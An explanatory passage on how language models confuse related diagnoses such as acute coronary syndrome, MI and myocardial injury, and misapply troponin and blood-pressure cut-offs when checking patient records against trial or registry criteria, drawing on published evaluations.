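# How language models confuse related diagnoses and misjudge clinical cut-offs

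## The task: matching a patient's record to a clinical definition

A clinical definition is a written rule for deciding who counts as having a disease or an abnormal finding. Researchers, hospitals and drug regulators apply these rules to patient records, and they now use large language models for part of the reading. These models are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce written responses to written input.

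The model receives a patient's record and a criterion. The record may include doctors' notes, laboratory results, diagnosis codes and imaging reports. The criterion is one written condition, such as "myocardial infarction in the past six months" or "blood pressure at or above 140/90". The model returns "met", "not met" or "not enough information".

In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate "not enough information" from "not met" and reserve "not enough information" for cases where the required facts are missing or unresolved. For example, it applies when a criterion sets a minimum duration for a symptom and the note mentions the symptom but not how long it lasted. Such cases are common. In one of their test sets, "not enough information" was the reference answer used to score the models for 243 of 774 conditions.

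Some older tests had no such option. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (2019) describes a public competition from 2018 in which programs had to label each criterion "met" or "not met". One criterion concerned HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar. The correct label was "not met" both for patients with a normal result and for patients with no result on file. This does little harm in a competition, but in a clinic it hides which patients only need a blood test to settle whether they meet the criterion.

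The answer also shows whether the patient meets the criterion, which is different from being eligible for the trial. If a trial excludes people with a recent heart attack, a patient marked "met" on that criterion is ineligible.

### Where the task arises and what errors cost

Recruitment is the most mature use of AI in running clinical trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026). Staff check each candidate's record against a list of inclusion and exclusion criteria, mostly by hand. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, cite estimates that about 30% of randomised trials stop early and that 36.7% of those stop because of poor recruitment. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, reports that 20 to 25% of patients cannot be classified on first review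 because their data are incomplete or ambiguous. About a quarter of those who go on to formal screening turn out not to qualify, after the trial has paid for their examinations and tests.

A wrong "not met" on an inclusion criterion loses the trial a participant and may deprive the patient of a treatment. People make this error often. In a comparison on 55 patients in *Translating evidence into practice* (2026), manual screening identified 36.4% of the truly eligible patients, while an adapted version of the matching system TrialGPT identified 81.8%. A wrong "met" can lead a trial to enroll someone who fails a key criterion. *Practical Guidelines for Standardised Resolution of Important Protocol Deviations in Clinical Trials* (2024) warns that enrolling such people can compromise both the safety and the scientific value of a study. Mills, Newby and colleagues note in *Fifth Universal Definition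 of Myocardial Infarction* (2026) that many heart-attack trials never confirmed the diagnosis by imaging the arteries, so they may have enrolled people who had no heart attack and underestimated the treatment's effect.

Registries, which are databases of everyone with a given disease, need the same judgement on a larger scale. Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on this task for cancer registries in *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*. Health systems also feed model output into performance dashboards, according to *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention* (2026). People may never look at the individual answers again, so errors turn into wrong counts. Such counts can be far off even without AI. Mills and colleagues report that in two European countries, fewer than 20% of patients who met the criteria for one class of heart attack received a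 heart-attack code.

Drug regulators use case definitions to look for side effects. For *LLM and CQL computable phenotypes for myocarditis adverse event feature and outcome*, Gaspar, Roberts and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Food and Drug Administration to study myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. A model answered yes-or-no questions about symptoms, blood tests, scans and biopsies, and a fixed rule combined the answers into "definite", "probable" or "not present". Missed cases can hide a side effect, and false ones can suggest a side effect that does not exist.

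The error affects patients most directly in decision support, where software advises a clinician during care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial of such a system at 16 sites. Confusing two kinds of heart attack in this setting can change the treatment. In *Assessment and Treatment of Patients With Type 2 Myocardial Infarction* (2019), DeFilippis, Chapman and colleagues warn that doctors who too readily blame another illness for a heart attack may delay or withhold the treatment that a blocked artery needs.

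### Acute coronary syndrome, infarction and injury

The coronary arteries supply blood to the heart muscle, or myocardium. Acute coronary syndrome (ACS) is a sudden fall in that blood flow. Usually a fatty deposit in the artery wall breaks open or wears away, and a clot forms on it. The muscle beyond the clot runs short of oxygen, a state called ischaemia.

If the shortage of blood kills heart muscle, the patient has had a myocardial infarction (MI), or heart attack. If it does not, the diagnosis may be unstable angina. This means new chest symptoms at rest or on slight effort, or a sudden worsening of old ones, with repeated blood tests that rule out an MI.

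Doctors divide MIs by the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In ST-elevation MI (STEMI), the ST segment, a normally flat stretch after the main spike of each beat, is raised. This generally means that an artery has closed completely and needs reopening at once. Non-ST-elevation MI (NSTEMI) lacks this elevation. *Non-ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Asadourian and Ambrose, 2026) quotes a figure that NSTEMI makes up about 70% of the roughly 780,000 ACS cases a year in the United States. The division is useful but rough, since Mills and colleagues point out that up to one in four patients managed as NSTEMI also have a closed artery.

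Myocardial injury is a wider category than myocardial infarction (MI). It means damage to heart muscle from any cause, shown by a raised level of the protein troponin in the blood. *Defining myocardial infarction* (DeFilippis and Blaha, 2025) describes MI as myocardial injury caused by ischaemia. Myocarditis, sepsis, a clot in the lung and hard exercise can all raise troponin without an MI.

ACS and MI overlap, but neither contains the other. Unstable angina is an ACS without an MI. Severe anaemia can cause an MI without ACS, because the blood carries too little oxygen for the heart and muscle can die with no new blockage in any coronary artery. Mills and colleagues, whose 2026 definition changed the classes of MI, call this a secondary MI. They describe ACS as an umbrella term for unstable angina and primary MI, which starts in the coronary arteries.

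| What happened | ACS | MI | Acute myocardial injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable angina | yes | no | no |
| STEMI or NSTEMI from a clot in a coronary artery | yes | yes | yes |
| MI from severe anaemia | no | yes | yes |
| Myocarditis | no | no | yes |

The wording in real records is looser than the table's. Wenger (2024), in *What US Cardiology Can Learn From the 2023 ESC Guidelines*, describes ACS as a spectrum of unstable angina, NSTEMI and STEMI, which fits the table only if "NSTEMI" and "STEMI" never refer to an MI from anaemia. *Clinical Interpretation of Serum Troponin in the Era of High-Sensitivity Testing* (2024) recommends that restriction, but Asadourian and Ambrose count anaemia among the causes of NSTEMI. So the word "NSTEMI" in a note is not enough to tell whether the patient had an ACS.

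Written criteria depend on the boundaries between related diagnoses. *Naoxintong capsule as adjunctive therapy in ACS* (2026), a randomised trial, accepted patients with STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina. A patient with unstable angina meets that criterion but would not meet one that requires an MI.

### Troponin, blood pressure and cut-offs

Troponin helps heart muscle to contract, and damaged muscle releases it into the blood. Laboratories measure either troponin T or troponin I, which need separate tests. After a typical MI, the level starts to climb within two to three hours, peaks between 12 and 24 hours, and stays up for days or weeks, so a single result is hard to interpret without its date. Some laboratories report the level in nanograms per millilitre. Others use nanograms per litre, which makes the number a thousand times larger for the same blood.

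A blood pressure reading has two numbers, both in millimetres of mercury. The first, systolic pressure, is the pressure in the arteries while the heart contracts. The second, diastolic pressure, is the pressure while the heart relaxes between beats.

A cut-off is the value at which a patient's classification changes under a guideline or case definition. For troponin, Mills and colleagues use the 99th percentile, the level that 99% of a healthy reference group do not exceed. They set it separately for women and men, and its value depends on the test because manufacturers have not standardised their tests against each other. Gaspar and colleagues used fixed values in their vaccine work, above 0.01 ng/mL for troponin T and above 0.015 ng/mL for troponin I. Guidelines use different cut-offs for blood pressure, including 140/90.

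A clinical cut-off needs a number, a direction, and a rule for values that fall exactly on the number. For example, Kern tested a hypothetical cancer trial that accepts patients whose creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is at or below 1.5 mg/dL. *A rule-based approach to identify patient eligibility criteria for clinical trials* (2019) reports that the creatinine criterion in the 2018 competition was "met" only above 1.5. A result of 1.5 therefore meets only Kern's criterion, and a result of 1.6 meets only the competition's. A blood pressure threshold of 140/90 is a pair of cut-offs, so the criterion must also specify whether passing one of them is enough.

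Ordinary software also makes errors on values near a cut-off. *Troponin elevation pattern and subsequent cardiac and non-cardiac outcomes* (2021) describes fixed rules that sorted hospital episodes by type of heart damage. The rules agreed with the judgement of two clinicians on about 85% of 6,362 episodes. Most errors came from borderline troponin levels, borderline changes between two measurements, and coronary disease that nobody had coded.

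### What a language model does with the record

Before a language model reads text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or short runs of digits, so "0.012" can reach the model in several pieces. Each model accepts a limited number of tokens at once. Many of the records that Gaspar and colleagues used were too long, so they split them into portions of about 20,000 tokens.

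The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map with many dimensions. Training tends to place terms that occur in similar sentences close together, so two terms can be close and still name different diseases. Researchers can also compute an embedding for a whole sentence, and *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes a study that used such embeddings to group similar trial criteria.

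A prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model. For this task, it usually contains the criterion, some instructions and the record. In their prompts, Gaspar and colleagues asked the model to state whether a finding was present, when it occurred and whether that date fell within a set window, and to explain its answer.

The model writes its reply one token at a time, often with an element of chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers can avoid this for arithmetic through tool use, in which the model writes a request to a program such as a calculator and the program's result goes into the text the model is working from. Kern instead used a model only for extraction, which means finding each value and writing it into a named field. A rule engine, which is software that applies fixed written rules and gives the same answer every time, compared the values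 with the cut-offs.

### Scoring the answers

Tests of these systems often use three measures. For a yes-or-no question, TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
- F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found: $F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$.
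- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for answers no better than chance: $\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$.

When there are more than two possible answers, researchers often compute F1 for each answer and take the average, called macro-F1.

Accuracy overstates how well a system performs when true cases are rare. In the larger test in *Translating evidence into practice*, 11 of 149 patients were eligible. The adapted TrialGPT found nine of them, missed two and wrongly passed three others. Its accuracy was about 97%, its F1 0.78 and its MCC 0.77. A program that rejected every patient would still have an accuracy of about 93%, but its F1 would be zero. How large an improvement looks can also depend on the measure. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (2026) reports that a system called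 RECTIFIER identified symptomatic heart failure with 97.9% accuracy, against 91.7% for trained staff. That gain looks modest, but the gain in MCC was larger, at 0.924 against 0.721.

### An invented record

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman visits a clinic today. Each entry in her record is of a familiar kind. According to one note, she was "treated for ACS" four months ago. A laboratory result is recorded as "troponin 0.012 ng/mL", without the form of troponin. Her blood pressure was 138/92 at her last visit and is 134/82 today.

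Someone screening her for a trial might ask a model:

1. Has she had an MI in the past six months?
2. Is her troponin raised?
3. Is her blood pressure above the cut-off?

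## Choosing the definition and the cut-off

None of these three questions has a right answer yet. The first depends on which edition of the definition of MI applies, the second on the laboratory's test and the patient's sex, and the third on which blood pressure guideline the trial follows. If a criterion leaves these choices open, the model has to make them, and nobody can say whether its answer is wrong.

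### From numbered types to three categories

Cardiologists set out what counts as an MI in a consensus document, the Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction. Four heart societies (the European Society of Cardiology, the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and the World Heart Federation) published its fifth edition on 28 August 2026. The fourth edition, from 2018, had numbered types of MI from 1 to 5. Mills and colleagues replaced the numbers with three categories:

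- A primary MI starts on its own, from a sudden problem in a coronary artery.
- A secondary MI follows another acute illness that leaves the heart muscle short of oxygen, such as severe anaemia or a very fast heartbeat.
- A procedure-related MI is a complication of a heart operation or catheter procedure in the previous 30 days.

The new categories do not match the old types one for one. Type 1 covered only clots on a fatty deposit. Type 2 grouped tears and spasms of the coronary arteries with anaemia and low blood pressure, although patients with these conditions need different tests and treatments. The fifth edition moves tears and spasms to primary MI.

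It also makes a secondary MI harder to confirm. Doctors now need imaging that shows either a narrowed coronary artery or new heart muscle damage in a pattern that fits a shortage of blood. The narrowing must be at least 70%, or at least 50% if measurements show that it limits blood flow. Mills and colleagues expect that most patients with a suspected secondary MI will have neither finding.

Every patient in the table has chest pain and a rise in troponin. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds an artery open.

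| Cause | Fourth edition (2018) | Fifth edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Clot on a fatty deposit in a coronary artery | type 1 | primary |
| Tear or spasm of a coronary artery | type 2 | primary |
| Clot in a one-year-old stent | type 4b | primary |
| Severe anaemia, with no badly narrowed artery and no new muscle damage on imaging | type 2 | not an MI |

The fourth edition's troponin cut-off for patients who had undergone bypass surgery failed in practice. It required a level more than ten times the 99th percentile, along with other evidence. Mills and colleagues cite a large international study in which 97.5% of heart-surgery patients exceeded that cut-off. Only levels more than 218 times the 99th percentile were associated with a higher risk of death. The fifth edition therefore bases the diagnosis on imaging and uses troponin mainly to decide who needs a scan.

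The new edition also grades its diagnoses. A primary MI is "likely" when a rise or fall in troponin accompanies symptoms or changes on the electrocardiogram, and "confirmed" once imaging shows the cause or the damage. Where hospitals have neither troponin tests nor heart scans, doctors may "presume" an MI from symptoms and the electrocardiogram. In *The Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction*, Zaman, Makarious and colleagues (2026) accept that this may produce some false diagnoses. If a criterion specifies only "MI", it is unclear whether a likely or presumed MI counts.

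Sources differ even on what the everyday term "heart attack" covers. The European Society of Cardiology's announcement (2026) describes heart attacks as one type of MI, while the World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* uses the term for all three categories.

A model trained before August 2026 has no text from the fifth definition in its training data and is likely to use the fourth. Later training may help only gradually, because new text still uses the old scheme. In a review published in October 2026, Asadourian and Ambrose still sort MIs into types 1 to 5 and hope for a fifth definition. Patients' records will also contain the numbered types for years. A program cannot update old notes by replacing "type 2" with "secondary", because a type 2 MI from a torn artery is now primary and one from anaemia may no longer be an MI.

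Giving the model the current text avoids this problem, but someone has to check the text first. In at least one online copy of the fifth edition, the prose gives 2.5 mm as a limit for ST elevation in men under 40, while a table gives the same limit for men over 40. Using the text this way may also require a licence. The European Society of Cardiology requires a formal licence for any use of its guidelines in software tools or generative AI, according to the notice on its page for the definition by Mills and colleagues.

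### Troponin limits for women

Healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men. A single limit for both sexes is therefore too high for women, so it misses some who have heart-muscle damage, and it is too low for men. Mills and colleagues report that the women's limit for the newest troponin T test is half the men's. Zaman and colleagues point out that the fourth edition recommended separate limits but did not require them. The fifth edition includes them in the criteria for myocardial injury, and therefore in the criteria for all three categories of MI.

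Suppose a laboratory's troponin test has an upper limit of 10 ng/L for women, 20 ng/L for men and 15 ng/L for both sexes combined. The woman in the invented record has a troponin of 0.012 ng/mL, which is 12 ng/L. Her result is raised under the women's limit but normal under the combined limit.

The right limit may also differ from the one in the notes. Emergency departments often decide who can safely go home using fast testing schemes that apply the same thresholds to women and men. Mills and colleagues stress that these thresholds are for sorting patients by risk, not for defining myocardial injury. Age is also a problem, because no manufacturer has sought approval for age-adjusted limits. Among patients with a suspected MI, about one in three of those over 75 have a raised troponin, compared with one in 20 of those under 50.

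A single raised result does not establish an MI, which requires acute injury. Acute injury means a rise or fall between measurements, with at least one value above the limit. Chronic injury requires at least two raised values while the patient is stable. Mills and colleagues give no universal figure for how large a change must be. A change of less than 20% suggests chronic injury, but they warn that this figure reflects only the imprecision of the tests.

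### The same events under two schemes

The Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, an American study, shows how much the choice of definition can change a count. It enrolled 6,809 adults without known heart disease between 2000 and 2002 and has followed them since. By the end of 2014, researchers had collected 4,075 possible heart and circulation events that needed a doctor's review. The original reviewers decided only whether each event was an MI, using symptoms, electrocardiograms and several blood tests, some older than troponin. They counted 333 MIs.

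*Etiological myocardial injury classification versus binary myocardial infarction classification* (Tomar, Lidani and colleagues, 2026) reports a second review of the same 4,075 events. Cardiologists classified the events between 2022 and 2025 without seeing the earlier classifications. They followed the fourth edition of the MI definition and could also choose acute or chronic injury without an MI. They counted 406 MIs.

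The MI totals differ by only 73, but 221 events were MIs under one scheme and not the other. Another 259 were MIs under both. Of the 221, 74 were MIs only under the old scheme, and 55 of these became acute injury without a shortage of blood under the new one. The other 147 were MIs only under the new scheme, including 105 type 2 MIs.

Now imagine a model that reproduces the new answers perfectly, and a tester who scores it against the old ones. Its accuracy would be about 95%, but its F1 would be only 0.70:

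$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 259}{2 \times 259 + 147 + 74} \approx 0.70$$

The model would have made no mistake by its own definition.

The definition may not account for the whole gap. Tomar and colleagues note that different doctors did the second review, years later, and may have been more likely to recognise small MIs. They also suggest that the answer depends on the available categories, since reviewers who can only say yes or no have no separate category for an injury. The same could happen with a model that has to choose between "MI" and "no MI".

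The fifth edition would probably change the count again, because 182 of the 406 MIs were type 2, which was always the least stable part of the scheme. Asadourian and Ambrose cite published estimates that type 2 makes up anywhere from under 5% to over 70% of all MIs, and they think differences between patients are unlikely to explain that range.

### 130/80 or 140/90

Hypertension means persistently high blood pressure. The 2025 guideline of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology sets the cut-off at 130/80 mmHg in the clinic. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline sets it at 140/90 mmHg. Under both guidelines, it is enough for either the upper (systolic) or the lower (diastolic) number to reach its cut-off.

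| Clinic reading | American guideline (2025) | European guideline (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | systolic 130 or more, or diastolic 80 or more | systolic 140 or more, or diastolic 90 or more |
| "Elevated" blood pressure | systolic 120–129 and diastolic below 80 | below the hypertension range, with systolic 120–139 or diastolic 70–89 |
| 134/82 | hypertension range | elevated |

The woman's reading today, 134/82, is above the American systolic and diastolic cut-offs for hypertension but below both European ones. The word "elevated" can mislead here because the two guidelines use it for different ranges. "Europe" is also too imprecise, because the European Society of Hypertension, a separate body, sets hypertension at 140/90 too, but its 2023 guideline would call 134/82 "high-normal".

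Under either guideline, doctors would not normally diagnose hypertension from one such reading. Blood pressure changes from minute to minute with movement, pain, talking and worry, and some people have high readings only in a clinic. The American guideline calls for an average of at least two readings on at least two occasions. Under the European one, doctors preferably confirm the diagnosis with measurements outside the clinic, using lower cut-offs of 135/85 at home and 130/80 for the average over 24 hours.

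Whether the woman meets "140/90 or above" depends on which reading is used. At her last visit she had 138/92, which meets it on the diastolic number alone. Today's 134/82 does not meet it, and neither does the average of the two visits, 136/87. If the criterion was meant to require both numbers, the last visit's reading does not meet it either. With a cut-off of 130/80, she meets the criterion on all three readings, whether it requires one number or both.

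A reading also differs from a diagnosis. Someone who takes tablets for hypertension may have a reading of 124/76 and still have the disease. A patient can therefore meet the criterion "has hypertension" without meeting "blood pressure at or above 140/90", or the reverse.

### When a model drafts the definition

A research team could ask the model to write the definition. Yan, Ong and colleagues (2023) tried this in October 2023 with ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Bard, as described in *Large Language Models Facilitate the Generation of Electronic Health Record Phenotyping Algorithms*. Each chatbot was asked to write database queries to find patients with type 2 diabetes, dementia or hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid gland). It first listed the criteria and how to combine them, then turned them into a query. After five attempts, the researchers showed all five queries to a new session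 and asked for a better one.

Three experts graded the queries from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The average grade was 2.57 for ChatGPT-4, 2.43 for ChatGPT-3.5, 1.91 for Claude 2 and 1.20 for Bard. The extra round of revision made no significant difference to the grades.

The researchers then ran the revised ChatGPT queries on the records of 84,821 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They compared the results with those from rules that clinicians in the eMERGE research network had already validated. In the table, "found" is the share of eMERGE cases that the query identified, and "correct" is the share of patients identified by the query who were eMERGE cases.

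| Condition | ChatGPT-4 found | ChatGPT-4 correct | ChatGPT-3.5 found | ChatGPT-3.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 96.6% | 53.3% | 0% | no picks |
| Dementia | 24.4% | 96.3% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Hypothyroidism | 99.9% | 9.6% | 99.9% | 10.7% |

Most of the queries joined their criteria with only "and" or only "or", which made them too strict or too loose. ChatGPT-4's dementia query, for example, required a prescription as well as a diagnosis code, symptom or test, and missed three-quarters of the cases.

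The 9.6% for hypothyroidism looks worse than it is. It implies that the query picked about 21,000 patients, of whom 2,029 were eMERGE cases and only 258 had been classed by eMERGE as clearly free of the disease. The eMERGE rule put the rest in neither group, so whether they count as errors depends on how one treats undecided patients.

The cut-offs were less reliable than the lists of tests. ChatGPT-3.5 chose fasting blood glucose, a sensible test for diabetes, but set the cut-off at 6.5 mg/dL, a level almost every living person exceeds, instead of 125 mg/dL. It had probably used the number from HbA1c, another diabetes test, for which the usual cut-off is 6.5%. The same query also included codes for type 1 diabetes.

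These models are now three years old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The study is still useful as a list of what to check in any drafted rule: the codes, the numbers and their units, and the "and"s and "or"s. In their 2026 vaccine work, Gaspar and colleagues instead used a fixed rule to define myocarditis.

### What a written criterion must fix

Whoever writes the criterion should decide seven things before a model processes any records. How to present them in the prompt is a separate question.

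1. The clinical entity and its exclusions. "MI" should come with a statement on whether unstable angina, injury without infarction, and likely or presumed MIs count.
2. The edition of the guideline or definition, with its year. For older records, the author should also say how to treat the numbered types.
3. The unit, and for troponin also the form, the manufacturer's test and the limit for the patient's sex.
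4. The boundary: "above" or "at or above", and for a pair of cut-offs, "and" or "or".
5. The reading that counts, which could be the latest, the highest or an average, and where staff must have taken it.
6. The time window, and the date from which it runs. "Past six months" could run back from today, from the screening visit or from the patient's consent.
7. The meaning of silence. If a full medical history never mentions an MI, the author may decide to treat that as "no MI". A missing troponin result gives no such reassurance, and "not enough information" is the safer answer.

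For the woman's blood pressure, a complete criterion might read: "Mean of the two most recent clinic readings, taken on different days within the three months up to and including today, is at least 140 mmHg systolic or at least 90 mmHg diastolic (European Society of Cardiology, 2024). With fewer than two readings, answer 'not enough information'." If her previous visit was within those three months, her mean is 136/87 and the answer is "not met". If it was earlier, only today's reading counts and the answer is "not enough information".

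## How models mix up related diagnoses and tests

Even when a criterion is complete, the model still has to find the right clinical entity in the record. A clinical entity is a diagnosis, finding or test that medicine defines separately. The record may contain an entity closely related to the one the criterion names. Published error analyses describe four ways that models confuse related entities.

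| Confusion | Correct reading | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A broad diagnosis for a specific one | iron-deficiency anaemia | anaemia |
| One form or stage of a disease for another | stage 5 kidney disease | stage 3 kidney disease |
| A finding for a disease | ST elevation without a blocked artery | heart attack from a blocked artery |
| One test for a similar one | troponin I | troponin T |

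Most of these studies asked models to name a diagnosis. This is harder than checking one criterion because the model has to choose among many diseases, so the studies' error rates are a poor guide to error rates in trial screening. The same confusions can still occur there.

### Answers that are too broad

In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, general practice cases in Chinese. In one case of coronary artery disease, seven of the ten answered only "coronary artery disease/stable angina". Stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with effort. The seven models named the right disease but left out a grade for how well the heart was working, which the doctors who marked the answers also wanted. Across 27 cases that needed a grade, stage or risk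 level, DeepSeek-R1 fell short in 7 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 20.

The same models also invented detail. Qwen2.5-72B added unsupported grades or stages in 42 of 43 cases, including "acute appendicitis Grade 0", and left out needed ones in 14 of the 27. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small model with extra medical training, invented a grade in only one of the 43 but left out needed ones in 12 of the 27. Telling a model to be more specific could therefore lead it to invent grades or stages instead of leaving out needed ones.

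An answer can also become too broad because of the software around the model. Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *medIKAL*, combined Qwen models with a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to symptoms, drugs and tests. Their program scored each candidate disease $D$ by its distance from the items $e_j$ in the patient's record, counted in links:

$$\text{score}(D) = \sum_j \frac{1}{\text{distance}(D, e_j)}$$

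Only the highest-scoring candidates reached the model's final step. Items linked to iron-deficiency anaemia were often linked at least as strongly to anaemia, so the broad diagnosis tended to rank higher. In one record of a patient with bleeding stomach cancer, iron-deficiency anaemia scored too low to reach the final step, and the system output "anaemia". A better language model might not have helped, because the specific diagnosis had already been excluded.

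Gema, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at MEDIQA-CORR 2024*, saw a similar tendency when GPT-3.5 corrected errors in clinical notes. Its corrections were often generic. When the researchers gave it a choice of answers as specific as the phrase in the note, a score for similarity to the correct text rose from 0.54 to 0.65. They also pointed the model to the suspect phrase in this version, so the choices may not explain the whole increase.

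A criterion such as "MI in the past six months" sets how specific the answer must be, but a model can still misread a broad term in a note as a specific one.

### One form of a disease for another

In *DiReCT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured how much less accurate models are at identifying the exact diagnosis than the disease group. They took 511 hospital notes, removed any text that gave away the final diagnosis, and had models work down a decision tree. For acute coronary syndrome, the tree ended in STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina.

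| Model | Right disease group | Right exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 36.4% |

Even when GPT-4 Turbo chose the right group, it failed to reach the right diagnosis about a quarter of the time. Some of these failures occurred because the system stopped when it found no evidence for any of the next branches, not because it confused one diagnosis with another.

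Heart disease was among the hardest areas. GPT-4 Turbo reached the exact diagnosis in 45.8% of the cardiology notes, compared with 75.3% of the neurology notes. The cardiology figure covers 184 notes, including 65 on acute coronary syndrome and 52 on heart failure, so it does not measure how well the model distinguishes between STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina.

Wang and colleagues also ran the task without the decision tree. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.6% when given a list of the possible final diagnoses and 7.4% without the list. The researchers attributed much of the drop to wording, because the model's names for diseases often did not match the reference names. A low score can therefore reflect different terminology as well as medical mistakes.

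Newer models also often miss the exact diagnosis. *CardioVascBench* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 36 systems on 1,088 records from a Chinese cardiology department. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the hospital's main diagnosis first in 47.1% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did so in 39.0%. The misses include other disagreements as well as confusions between diagnoses, because a plausible diagnosis counted as wrong if the hospital had not listed it.

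Kong and colleagues examined which diseases were confused with each other in only three systems, all built on small models. A general model made scattered errors. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, made less scattered errors but still confused clinically similar conditions. When Lingshu-7B had access to a knowledge graph and guidelines, its answers matched the correct diagnoses more closely. The scoring may have hidden some confusions, because a program accepted any answer whose embedding was close enough to that of the reference diagnosis, and related diseases can also have close embeddings.

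Models can also confuse acute and chronic disease. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) describes a patient with pneumonia whose chest pressure and cough had lasted two weeks. The model favoured long-term conditions such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, perhaps because two weeks seemed long for an infection.

### A finding for a disease

No published study seems to have directly tested whether models label myocardial injury as MI. The closest evidence comes from other clinical findings with several possible causes.

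ST elevation on an electrocardiogram can mean a blocked coronary artery, but thickened heart muscle or inflammation of the sac around the heart can also produce it. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested readers on 36 tracings from patients whom doctors had sent for emergency imaging of the coronary arteries. The imaging showed an acute blockage in 24 patients and none in the other 12, many of whose tracings looked like a heart attack. In February 2026, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each read images of every tracing five times, and the majority answer counted. Queen of Hearts is a separate neural network trained only for this task.

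| Reader | Blockages found, out of 24 | False alarms, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists (majority of five) | 16 | 1 |
| Emergency residents (majority of five) | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro reported a blockage in half of the patients who had none. Its median stated confidence was 95% for both right and wrong answers, so it did not help identify errors. Both models' answers also varied between repeated readings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ChatGPT's five readings scored 0.49 and Gemini's scored 0.24, compared with 0.40 among the five specialists.

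The wording of the question may be part of the problem. Akar and colleagues asked whether the tracing showed a blockage "causing a STEMI", but counted every acute blockage as a correct "yes". They cite evidence that the usual ST-elevation criteria identify only about 43% of blockages. A reader who applied those criteria perfectly would therefore have missed some of the 24. The test is also small, and reading an image differs from reading a cardiologist's written report.

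The opposite mistake is to treat a normal test result as proof that a disease is absent. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports this mistake in a test of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 400 real emergency visits for chest pain. Each model saw the information available on arrival, ordered tests one at a time and then gave a diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 under rules that the researchers had adjusted to match a physician's ratings. Only a 4 or 5 counted as correct, and naming the wrong subtype earned at most a 3.

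Wu and colleagues found that the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was correct in about half of the cases, and that the models often based the diagnosis on a single test value. After a normal troponin result, they ruled out a heart problem in patients with known coronary disease who had unstable angina. A normal troponin cannot exclude unstable angina, which occurs without a myocardial infarction (MI). In the MI cases they got wrong, the models typically looked at about one of the three available troponin results.

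Ordering too few tests explains only part of this. In 45% of the failed cases, the same model also failed when it received the whole record at once. Some of these repeated failures happened because the model fixated on heart failure or one abnormal laboratory value. In others, it answered "chest pain" although the record showed a clear cause. Four emergency physicians also found the task hard, averaging 2.70 points on 307 of the cases against 3.41 for Qwen3.8-27B, but they were reading machine-translated records from an unfamiliar health system.

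A model can also name the effect of a disease instead of the disease. In the study by Jia and colleagues, one patient's heart pumped out only 27% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The doctors had diagnosed cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart. The system answered "chronic heart failure", which describes the weak pumping but not its cause.

### Troponin T for troponin I

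The best-documented case of a model confusing two tests is in a vaccine-safety study that Gaspar and colleagues published in September 2026. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which was the only language model available on the drug regulator's secure system and was several versions behind the best models of the time.

The patients came from two health systems, and all were diagnosed in hospital with myocarditis within 42 days of a COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers adjusted their prompts and rules on 10 patients and tested them on another 25. A fixed program turned each record into plain text, and the model then answered 24 yes-or-no questions per patient, or 600 in all. The reference answer to each question was the majority answer of three clinicians.

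Gaspar and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Rules alone:** A rule engine read only structured data, such as diagnosis codes and laboratory results.
- **Model alone:** Llama read the whole record as text, including the structured data.
- **Hybrid:** A program wrote the model's answers back into the record as new structured entries. The rule engine then read these together with the original data.

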